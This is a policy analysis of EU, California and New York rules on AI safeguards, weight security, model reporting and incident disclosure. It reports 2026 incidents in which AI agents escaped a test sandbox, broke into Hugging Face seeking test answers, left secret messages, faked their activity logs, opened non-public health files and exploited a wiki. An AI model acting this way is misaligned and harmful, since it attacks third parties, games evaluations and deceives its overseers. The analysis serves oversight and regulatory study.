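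Outside assessors that OpenAI engaged in November will examine its models during training and internal use, to complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz reproduces the four claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will examine: that training did not encourage the model to subvert its safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims are a good indication of what a safety case would have to prove. OpenAI's findings on Astra already cast doubt on the last claim.

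The proposal also has a gap in scope. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, it covers only reinforcement learning, not a model's internal or external deployment. OpenAI's compliance document for California and the EU has nearly the opposite coverage. It applies the company's risk processes to released models and "in some cases" to internal use, where a model might circumvent oversight. A signatory of the Code needs a process for every stage. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes such a process, with a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company also said that it now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

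Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was not sure that the September guidelines would be enough, but thought that fully implementing them would put the industry far ahead of where it is now. Nothing obliges other companies to adopt them. A later OpenAI proposal addresses this with common standards, under which companies would prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to pass an agreed capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from 1 December, notes that OpenAI did not specify how the thresholds would be enforced or what role governments would play.

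### The Security Goal and the controls behind it

If a model's weights are stolen, its developer's safeguards can lose all their benefit. Under Measure 6.1 of the Code, a signatory defines a "Security Goal" that specifies which attackers its security should withstand. The goal must cover outside attackers who do not work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors".

The glossary defines the outside attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. If the operation lasts six months, the full budget comes to about €17,000 per person per month, so the definition fits a well-funded criminal group.

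Insiders include disgruntled employees, senior managers, industrial spies who have taken jobs at the company, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of it. The term also covers accidental leaks.

Appendix 4 lists the security objectives and, for each one, controls that achieve it.

| Area | Main controls |
|---|---|
| General security | Multi-factor authentication, email filters against phishing, rules on removable media, regular software updates |
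| Stored weights | A register of every device that holds a copy, alerts if someone copies weights to an unmanaged device, encryption with at least 256-bit security, restricted entry to data centres |
| Weights in use | Checks at least every six months on who and what has access, security reviews of connected software, limits on how fast data can leave |
| Insiders | Background checks, staff training, isolation of models from other systems, checks for tampering with training data |
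| Proof that it works | Outside security reviews, frequent simulated attacks, rewards for people who report flaws, a team that responds to alerts |

Limiting how fast data can leave is effective because weights are large files. Meta's 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Copying it would take a thief more than nine days at one megabyte per second and over two and a half years at ten kilobytes per second. Compression would shorten these times, but a slow connection still gives the security team a chance to notice the theft.

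A signatory can replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies this in the Model Report. It can also introduce the controls in stages as its models become more capable. It must protect the weights until it publishes or securely deletes them, even if it withdraws the model from sale.

### How the minimum compares with RAND's security levels

The Code's description of outside attackers closely follows *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues that the Code mentions as relevant guidance. The report defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each by the strongest attack that a developer at that level could probably stop.

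| RAND level | Attackers | Approximate resources | Does the Code require protection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Yes |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Yes |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Yes, this is the minimum goal |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Only if the company expects such attackers |
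| SL5 | The most capable state hackers in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Only if the company expects such attackers |

The attacker's budget rises tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. Appendix 4 of the Code resembles RAND's near-term advice, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and testing the defences with simulated attacks. For SL5, RAND also recommends completely isolated networks and physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, neither of which the Code requires.

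Whether a signatory must defend against states depends on the phrase "other expected threat actors", which the Code doesn't define. The Code doesn't mention states, and the only outside attackers it describes are explicitly non-state. A company could therefore set its security goal at the minimum and argue that it had no specific reason to expect a state attack.

There are good arguments against that reading for a leading developer. The security goal must reflect the current and expected capabilities of the company's models, and a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems is an obvious target for intelligence agencies. A spy who gets a job at the company counts as an insider, regardless of who sent them. The company must also keep the risk from theft acceptable, which may be impossible for a very dangerous model if its security keeps out only criminals.

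The drafters had a practical reason not to demand more. RAND considered it impossible at the time to withstand the most capable state hackers, so a clear duty to do so would have put every signatory in breach or forced it to stop building such models. The Code could have required SL4 as a middle course. Because it leaves the question open, the AI Office can ask for more as models become more dangerous, but companies have no definite standard to prepare for.

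The minimum may also become less demanding over time, because it defines attackers by their number of skilled people, and AI models can increasingly do the work of such people. A criminal group using a model like Astra without working safeguards might achieve far more with €1 million than ten professionals could in 2024.

### What changes when the weights are open

Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can download and run the model. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model already available this way, since a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

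The Code does not explain how to compare a model with an open one. A model might be worse than an open one at programming and general knowledge but better at designing viruses. Read literally, the exemption leaves room for a developer to argue that a lower overall score is enough. That would defeat the exemption's purpose, and the recitals say to interpret the Code with the aim of reducing systemic risk. A sensible test would compare the abilities relevant to each risk. The exemption also covers more models as open models improve, without any decision by the AI Office. It does not affect Commitment 5, so an exempt model still needs safeguards on its behaviour.

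Open release weakens those safeguards too. Filters, account checks and monitors run on the company's computers, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusal training stays in the model, but further training can remove it. The effects of filtering the training data may last longer, since users have to supply the missing knowledge themselves. The company can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

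The Code doesn't ban open release. Measure 5.1 requires a company to consider how it will distribute the model and whether its safeguards can survive fine-tuning attacks, so refusal training that is appropriate for a model behind a company's own service might be inadequate for an open one. One of the measure's examples of staged access is to withhold the weights at first. Open release also lets researchers study the model without the developer's permission, and Measure 3.5 accepts a public download as a way to give independent evaluators access. If a model has dangerous abilities, though, the company's last chance to control the risk is when it decides whether to publish the weights, and its duty to secure them ends once they are public.

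### The binding duties on safeguards and security

Article 55(1)(b) of the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks from the development, sale or use of their models. Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Neither provision lists safeguards or describes the kind of attacker that providers must guard against. Unlike the Code, the article does not exempt models weaker than an open one, although the AI Office could decide that less protection is adequate for them.

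| Text | Safeguards on behaviour and use | Security of weights | Minimum attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments of 2023 | No specific safeguards against misuse | Invest in cybersecurity and protection against insiders | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1) | Mitigate systemic risks | Adequate protection for the model and its infrastructure | None |
| EU Code | Appropriate and robust under attack | Set a Security Goal and achieve the objectives in Appendix 4 | Ten professionals with up to €1 million, and insiders |
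| California SB 53 | Describe and follow an approach to mitigating catastrophic risk | Describe and follow practices to secure unreleased weights | None |
| New York RAISE Act as amended | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | None |

A provider that hasn't signed the Code, such as Meta, can therefore argue for a different standard of security, but it has to persuade the Commission that its protection is adequate.

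SB 53 lets each company set its own standard for securing weights. A large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. A company complies if it describes modest protections and provides them, so it has an incentive to word its commitments cautiously, as it does with thresholds.

The California law is more explicit about internal use. It requires a company's framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including risk from a model that circumvents oversight. OpenAI's compliance document looks narrower than the statute on this point.

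The first version of New York's RAISE Act called for reasonable protections that would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". The state could have used that wording to argue that protection against ordinary criminals was not enough. The 2026 amendments replaced it with a less strict duty, close to California's, that does not specify how capable an attacker the company must be able to stop.

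## Reports to regulators and the public

Outsiders can check a developer's thresholds, tests and safeguards only if the developer records its decisions and shares them. Under the EU Code, developers share detailed documents mainly with the AI Office, in confidence. California and New York rely mainly on public documents. The Seoul commitments and the G7 code also favour publication, but have few rules on what to publish or when.

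### One model through the EU calendar

Suppose a company is preparing its first model with systemic risk. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model meets or will meet the test. It does so on Monday 30 August 2027 and plans to release the model on Monday 4 October. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues then sets these deadlines:

| Latest date | What the company must do |
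|---|---|
| 20 September 2027 | Confirm its safety framework, with all internal approvals, two weeks before release |
| 27 September 2027 | Give the AI Office the unredacted framework, five business days after confirming it |
| 4 October 2027 | Give the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim version, by release |
| 25 October 2027 | Give the AI Office the full Model Report if it filed an interim one, 15 business days after release |
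| 4 April 2028 | Update the Model Report if the model is still among its most capable on the market |
| 4 October 2028 | Assess whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it |

The framework's other deadline, four weeks after notification, would fall on 27 September, so the earlier date applies.

This calendar leaves the AI Office little time to object before release. It may get the framework only a week ahead and the Model Report on the day of release. If the Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full report later. The interim report has to contain only the reasons for proceeding and any news that changes the wider risk picture, so the Office may read the argument for release three weeks before it sees the test results.

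The six-monthly update has exceptions, for instance if the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed or a more capable model will replace it within a month. Some events require an earlier update, such as a serious incident or a new test method that casts doubt on earlier results. If the company deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its original justification, it must finish a new assessment and update the report before the change goes live. It then has five business days to send the update to the Office, which may therefore learn of the change only after it has gone live.

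The yearly assessment must record any occasions when the company did not follow its own framework, and why. Measure 1.4 requires the company to send the AI Office the framework and its updates, but doesn't mention this assessment. The Office would probably have to ask for it, even though it may be the most revealing document of the set.

### What a Model Report contains

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 require:

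- a description of the model, its training, its uses and its versions, with the rules it should follow and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation)
- the reasons for proceeding
- the risks found, all relevant test results, the safeguards and security measures, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months
- any available reports by outside evaluators and security reviewers, within the limits of confidentiality
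- developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow

The reasons for proceeding, under Measure 7.2, matter most because they set out the company's justification and the conditions under which that justification would fail. For example, a company might argue that a model is safe to sell because its filters stop nearly all requests for help with nerve agents. One condition would be a jailbreak that reliably defeats the filters. If somebody publishes one, the company has to update the report and can't easily claim that its argument never depended on the filters.

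The company must also explain how it made the decision and whether outsiders, including governments, influenced it. OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra to the confidential US review in 2026, so its Model Report should tell the AI Office whether that review affected the release. Companies may redact a Model Report only where national security law requires it. Because the US review is based on a classified benchmark, OpenAI could redact much of its explanation under that exception.

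The report also contains the random samples from each relevant evaluation. Random selection stops a company from picking flattering examples, but the minimum of five is a small number. If a software fault ruined 10% of the test runs, the chance that at least one of five samples would come from a ruined run is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

With 30 samples, the chance rises to about 0.96, so the AI Office should probably use its right to ask for more samples from any test that matters to the decision.

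### What the public gets under the Code

Under Measure 10.2, a signatory publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken its safeguards. A Model Report summary must describe the risk assessment results and the safeguards at a high level, but it doesn't have to include the justification for proceeding, the conditions under which that justification would fail, or the samples. The measure sets no publication date, and a signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

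The company first decides whether publication is "necessary", and it could argue that it rarely is because the AI Office already assesses the risk. Outside researchers and the businesses that build on a model also help to find and reduce risks, and they need information to do so. The recitals favour reading "necessary" broadly enough to include this need, since they call for cooperation with academics and civil society. Outsiders would still find it hard to contest the company's decision without seeing the full report.

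Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that providers decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive and when to stop testing, but nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Her objection is too strong when applied to what signatories must tell the AI Office, because Measure 7.2 requires an account of the decision to proceed and Measure 10.1 requires companies to record their key decisions and provide the record on request. It is much more convincing when applied to the public, which has no right to see the account or the record.

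A provider that has not signed the Code does not have to send the AI Office a Model Report. But Article 53 of the Act requires it to keep technical documentation and hand it over on request, and the Commission can demand further information under Article 91. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August.

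Mondaq also reports that questions about safety, security and outside evaluation went to developers the Commission has not named, while separate requests to more than 30 companies concerned copyright and summaries of training data. If that is right, the figure of 30 that Arab 48 linked to safety measures does not show how many companies have systemic-risk duties.

### Publication under the Seoul and G7 codes

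The companies that made the White House commitments in 2023 promised to publish reports on significant new models. The Seoul commitments extended publication to the company's whole process for managing severe risks. Paragraph VII lets a signatory withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The signatory should still share the details with trusted actors, including its home government, as appropriate. This rule is stricter on commercial secrets than Measure 10.2, because the company has to weigh its own interest against the public's. But the Seoul text doesn't specify what form the information should take.

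OpenAI (2025) published an update on its commitments in February 2025. Its framework at the time allowed it to continue developing a model only if the risk after safeguards was "high" or lower. In April it replaced this rule with a requirement for sufficient safeguards during the development of Critical models. Both versions were public, so anyone could notice the change, but they did not show whether any model had come close to the old limit.

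The OECD runs the reporting framework for the G7's Hiroshima code. Companies answer a common questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers. This makes companies easier to compare, but the answers describe a company's general practice rather than each new model. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a submission that appears to be OpenAI's describes outside testing of GPT-4o and o1, both released in 2024, and refers readers to the system cards for more detail.

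A company can use the same document to report under several codes, so joining three codes does not necessarily triple what it publishes. Anthropic, for example, lists its system cards, frameworks and risk reports under the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and a separate Seoul business pledge.

### Public documents in the state laws

The core requirement of California's *SB 53* is that a large frontier developer "clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework on its website. The developer must also update the framework every year, according to ZwillGen (2025). A California State Assembly committee analysis describes the law as a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency for safety and accountability.

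Every frontier developer, even one below the revenue threshold, must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results.

California's government receives little from developers that the public does not. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models. They do so every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, and it does not require companies to send the state an unredacted framework.

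A company can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The EU Code has no such rule for public summaries, so readers may not know that anything is missing.

Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's amended RAISE Act will require publications similar to those under SB 53.

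| Instrument | Document | Recipient | Deadline | Permitted redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Safety framework | AI Office | Five business days after confirmation | None |
| EU Code | Model Report | AI Office | Release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | Only what national security law requires |
| EU Code | Summaries of both | Public, where necessary | None | Details that would weaken safeguards; sensitive commercial information |
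| EU AI Act, without the Code | Technical documentation | AI Office, on request | As the request specifies | None specified; officials must protect confidential information |
| Seoul commitments | Framework and information on how the company carries it out | Public; more detail for trusted actors | February 2025 for the framework; none since | Information that would increase risk; commercial secrets that outweigh the public benefit |
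| G7 Hiroshima code | Answers to a questionnaire | OECD, which publishes them | None that binds | The company chooses what to include |
| California SB 53 | Framework | Public | Yearly review; changes within 30 days | Trade secrets, security, public safety, legal requirements |
| California SB 53 | Transparency report | Public | By release | As for the framework |
| California SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | None specified |
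| New York RAISE Act as amended | Framework and transparency reports | Public | Much the same as California, from January 2027 | Much the same as California |

### What outsiders can confirm about OpenAI

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which also serves as the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. This was almost ten months after the EU duties began and almost five months after California's. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was already public, so the dates alone don't prove that the company had failed to publish what was required.

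OpenAI states in the new framework that it documents why a model's risks are acceptable and when that justification might no longer hold. These are two central requirements of Measure 7.2, but the public cannot verify that the documents exist.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before enforcement began, refers to the company's system cards and the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. System cards contain test results and descriptions of safeguards, so they could serve as the public summaries of Model Reports. The Model Spec covers much of what Measure 7.1 requires on intended behaviour. EU customers can also request model documentation through an online form, according to an OpenAI help page.

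Neither the May announcement nor the July post gives a date when the AI Office received a document. The European Commission's page on the Code lists OpenAI as a signatory but does not record what each signatory has filed. These sources therefore don't show whether the Office had a Model Report on GPT-6 Astra when the model's release began on 3 September, or whether OpenAI used the extension. If Astra went on the EU market that day and no exception applies, the first six-monthly update is due around 3 March 2027.

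### How much a company should publish

Parts of a Model Report would be dangerous to publish because they explain how testers drew out the model's most harmful abilities, where its safeguards are weak and how the company protects the weights. Publishing test questions would also spoil the tests, because later models might train on the answers. Competitors could learn from details of the model's architecture and the company's plans. Confidentiality may also make reports more honest, because a company has reason to record fewer doubts if it expects journalists and opposing lawyers to read them.

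The AI Office, however, is a single reader with limited staff. Outside researchers can find statistical errors, compare a company's claims across models and notice when it drops a rule. In California their scrutiny is essential, because no official routinely receives the unredacted framework. This scrutiny works only if the published statements are true, and Anthropic has argued that the law should explicitly forbid companies from lying about whether they follow their frameworks.

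Companies have a strong case for keeping test methods and security measures secret, but a much weaker one for withholding their reasons for releasing a model. A company can usually explain why it considers a risk acceptable without telling an attacker how to cause harm. Anthropic already publishes risk reports every three to six months that include its decisions on whether to continue developing and deploying its models, and it has outsiders review them. Anthropic does this voluntarily and could stop, but its practice suggests that the Code could have required public summaries to include the justification for release. Some of the conditions under which a justification would fail might point attackers to a weakness, but companies could still leave those out of the summaries.

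## Reporting serious incidents

An incident report covers something that has already gone wrong, unlike safety frameworks and Model Reports, which record what a developer expects of its models. It is useful only if it reaches an authority in time. As of July 2025, only China and the EU required such reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California has since added its own requirement, and New York will follow. The first real test of the new rules came in the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that models had left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

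### The deadlines in the EU Code

Under Measure 9.3 of the chapter by Samwald and colleagues, the deadline for a signatory's first report to the AI Office depends on what its model led to, directly or indirectly:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by an outsider or by the model itself
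- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or for a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

The reporting deadlines appear to be in calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. They run from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, which may be long after the event. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report.

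The deadline runs from when a developer learns of an incident, so one with poor monitoring may learn of it months late and still report on time. Measure 9.1 partly makes up for this by requiring signatories to search for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Signatories must also tell users and the businesses that build on their models how to report incidents.

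The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and the evidence of its role, the company's response and any advice for the authorities. If the company lacks some of this information, it can say so in the report. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution and must include a root cause analysis that covers the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm where possible and taken steps to assess and reduce the risk.

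A company does not have to file a separate report for a near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It includes data on near misses only if they appear connected to a serious incident. Under the recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission published a reporting template on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

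### What counts as an incident

The EU's binding reporting duty is shorter than the Code's. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", but does not specify a number of days. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

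Cyberattacks are not on that list, although the Code sets a deadline for reporting them. Under the Code's glossary, the Act's definition prevails if the two conflict. A signatory could therefore argue that a break-in is reportable only if it also causes one of the four results. The AI Office could reply that data theft and system damage often amount to serious harm to property or a breach of data protection rights, and that the five-day deadline would have little purpose if break-ins rarely counted. The European Commission (2025) issued draft guidance on the definition in September 2025, but it covers only high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes reports under Article 55.

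The state laws use a different term, "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define it identically. It has four categories:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or modification of them, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, as these laws define it, that has materialised
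- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour

Only the last category can apply before anyone is hurt.

| Text | Incidents covered | Recipient | Deadline | Models still in testing |
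|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) | Four kinds of serious harm | AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | Disputed |
| EU Code | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | AI Office and, as applicable, national authorities | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | The Code refers to the whole life of a model, but the Act's limits may apply |
| California SB 53 | Four categories, three of which require actual harm | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
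| New York RAISE Act as amended | As in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Yes |
| 2026 accord, as reported | None | None | None | Not applicable |

The accord came two months after the best-known of these incidents, but press accounts of the accord don't mention a duty to report such incidents. The Seoul commitments contain no such duty.

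### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access, and concluded that Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets, might be storing the answers to their test. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, using stolen credentials and other methods.

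Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. On 23 July, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had notified it, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* (2026). Commission officials later said that OpenAI had informed them before it told the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

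OpenAI therefore notified the right authority within the Code's deadline. Neither account shows that the notification was a formal incident report with the contents the Code requires. If OpenAI had filed such a report on 25 July, its first update would have been due by 22 August.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI had to report the attack at all. It was plainly a cyberattack in the Code's sense. But to meet the Act's own definition of a serious incident, it would have to count as serious harm to property or as a breach of rights such as data protection, and the known damage was limited.

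The other difficulty is that the model mainly responsible was never on sale. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by the European think tank cep, concludes that no clear reporting duty applied, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which does not fit an escape well.

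But there is a good argument that the incident was reportable. OpenAI described only the research model as unreleased. If Sol was already on the EU market, the exclusion for work before release would not cover it. Sol would still have counted as the same model with its filters off, because the Code's definition of a model includes versions with few or no safeguards. Its part in the attack would then be enough to require a report, since the Code covers indirect involvement. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also consider the incident reportable under the Act, but warn that future incidents may not be. If the research model had acted alone, the five-day reporting deadline would not have applied.

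California's SB 53 does cover unreleased models, and its report form includes a question about whether an incident involved a developer's internal use. But nobody was hurt in the OpenAI incident, so only the deception category could apply. KQED reads the law as excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because the evaluation was meant to bring out hacking skill, not to make the models deceive OpenAI. Their reading fits the wording better. They think the greatest obstacle to applying the category is its last condition, which requires the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

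The state quickly reached its own view. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Sixteen days later, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation which found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. This is much stronger evidence of deception than the state had in early August. It doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk, but it shows the weakness of a law that doesn't require a company to report until someone can establish deception, because the report would often be the best source of that evidence.

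New York's reporting duty was not yet in force. If it had been, the 72-hour deadline, counted from OpenAI's discovery, would have fallen on 23 July, and the same definition would have raised the same doubts.

### The files on the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

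No EU or US state authority is clearly entitled to a report on this incident, so the comparison is hypothetical. Opening files does not by itself kill anyone, disrupt infrastructure or damage property. The Act's reference to fundamental rights concerns obligations under EU law, which may not protect the people whose data an Australian agency holds. The other three results in the Act's definition are not limited to harm inside the EU, so the location alone would not rule out a report. The closest match is the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, and whether this breach was serious would depend on what the files contained. If the agent's model was still in testing, the research exemption would raise the same doubt as in the Hugging Face case.

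If the Code had applied, a five-day reporting deadline would have fallen no later than 5 September, since OpenAI knew of the breach by 31 August. The fifteen-day deadline for other serious harm would have fallen before 10 September unless OpenAI learned of the breach on or after 26 August. OpenAI would have had to send the report to the AI Office in Brussels, and telling the Australian government would not have met that requirement.

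SB 53 would have required OpenAI to report the incident only if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that pointed to catastrophic risk. The report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services or, from 2027, the office in New York. None of these texts requires a developer to tell the organisation whose system its model entered. Ordinary data breach laws usually place duties on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

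### What companies reported and how late

The clearest known filing under the Act concerns another OpenAI incident. From 11 May to 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems stored results and left hints for later agents on DseWiki, a little-used German site for software developers. Some also tried to exploit the site's security flaws. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that four outside researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although Reuters had found that the company's leadership had known about it for weeks.

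The Commission then confirmed that it had an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when it was filed, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay". The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that no measurable harm had been demonstrated, so it is unclear which of the Code's deadlines would apply. OpenAI may have filed out of caution, since it could do so without admitting that the incident was serious in the legal sense.

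OpenAI handled another case differently. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, the AI Office knew about a security incident called "RubyGems" and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Informal contact may give the Office much of the same information, but without the fixed contents and regular updates that the Code requires.

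Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest of the misconfigured tests to April and reports that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Commission officials said that Anthropic, like OpenAI, had briefed them before going public, but this does not establish that either company filed a formal report.

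KQED observed in July that Google DeepMind, Meta and others could have had such incidents without disclosing them. Meta and Google have since disclosed incidents in testing. Google signed the EU Code, so it has fixed deadlines for reporting cybersecurity breaches. Meta did not sign, so it is subject only to the Act's narrower definition of a serious incident and its duty to report without undue delay. None of the OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta breakouts triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

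| Incident | Began | Company's disclosure | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July, to the public | 10 days |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| OpenAI, German wiki | 11 May | 5 September, to the public | 117 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | April | 30 July, to the public | At least 91 days |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim had already announced the attack. Outsiders also found the activity on the German wiki. There are only a few cases, and companies may have needed some of the time to discover and investigate what had happened. Still, the cases suggest that a regulator who relies on developers to notice incidents will hear about some of them very late.

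Voluntary disclosure produced far more detail than California's SB 53 would have required. An SB 53 report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledged in its own technical report that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

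But OpenAI also set the limits of the outside inquiry. According to Mission Local, the investigators could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how the company had responded. The Code requires a root cause analysis that covers failed safeguards, so a formal report to the AI Office should include some information about safeguards that the independent investigators had to leave out.

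### Whether reporting should depend on harm

A high threshold has some advantages. Agencies with few technical staff could miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones, and writing reports in the first days of an incident takes engineers away from containing it. A spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

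Arnold and Llerena argue that the threshold is much too high for such a short report, because the government will already know about an incident that has killed dozens of people. They would require companies to report model theft and loss of control even when no harm results, as well as unexpected events that reveal dangerous capabilities or failed safeguards. To limit the burden, a company could send a simple notice first and the details once it has contained the problem. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports.

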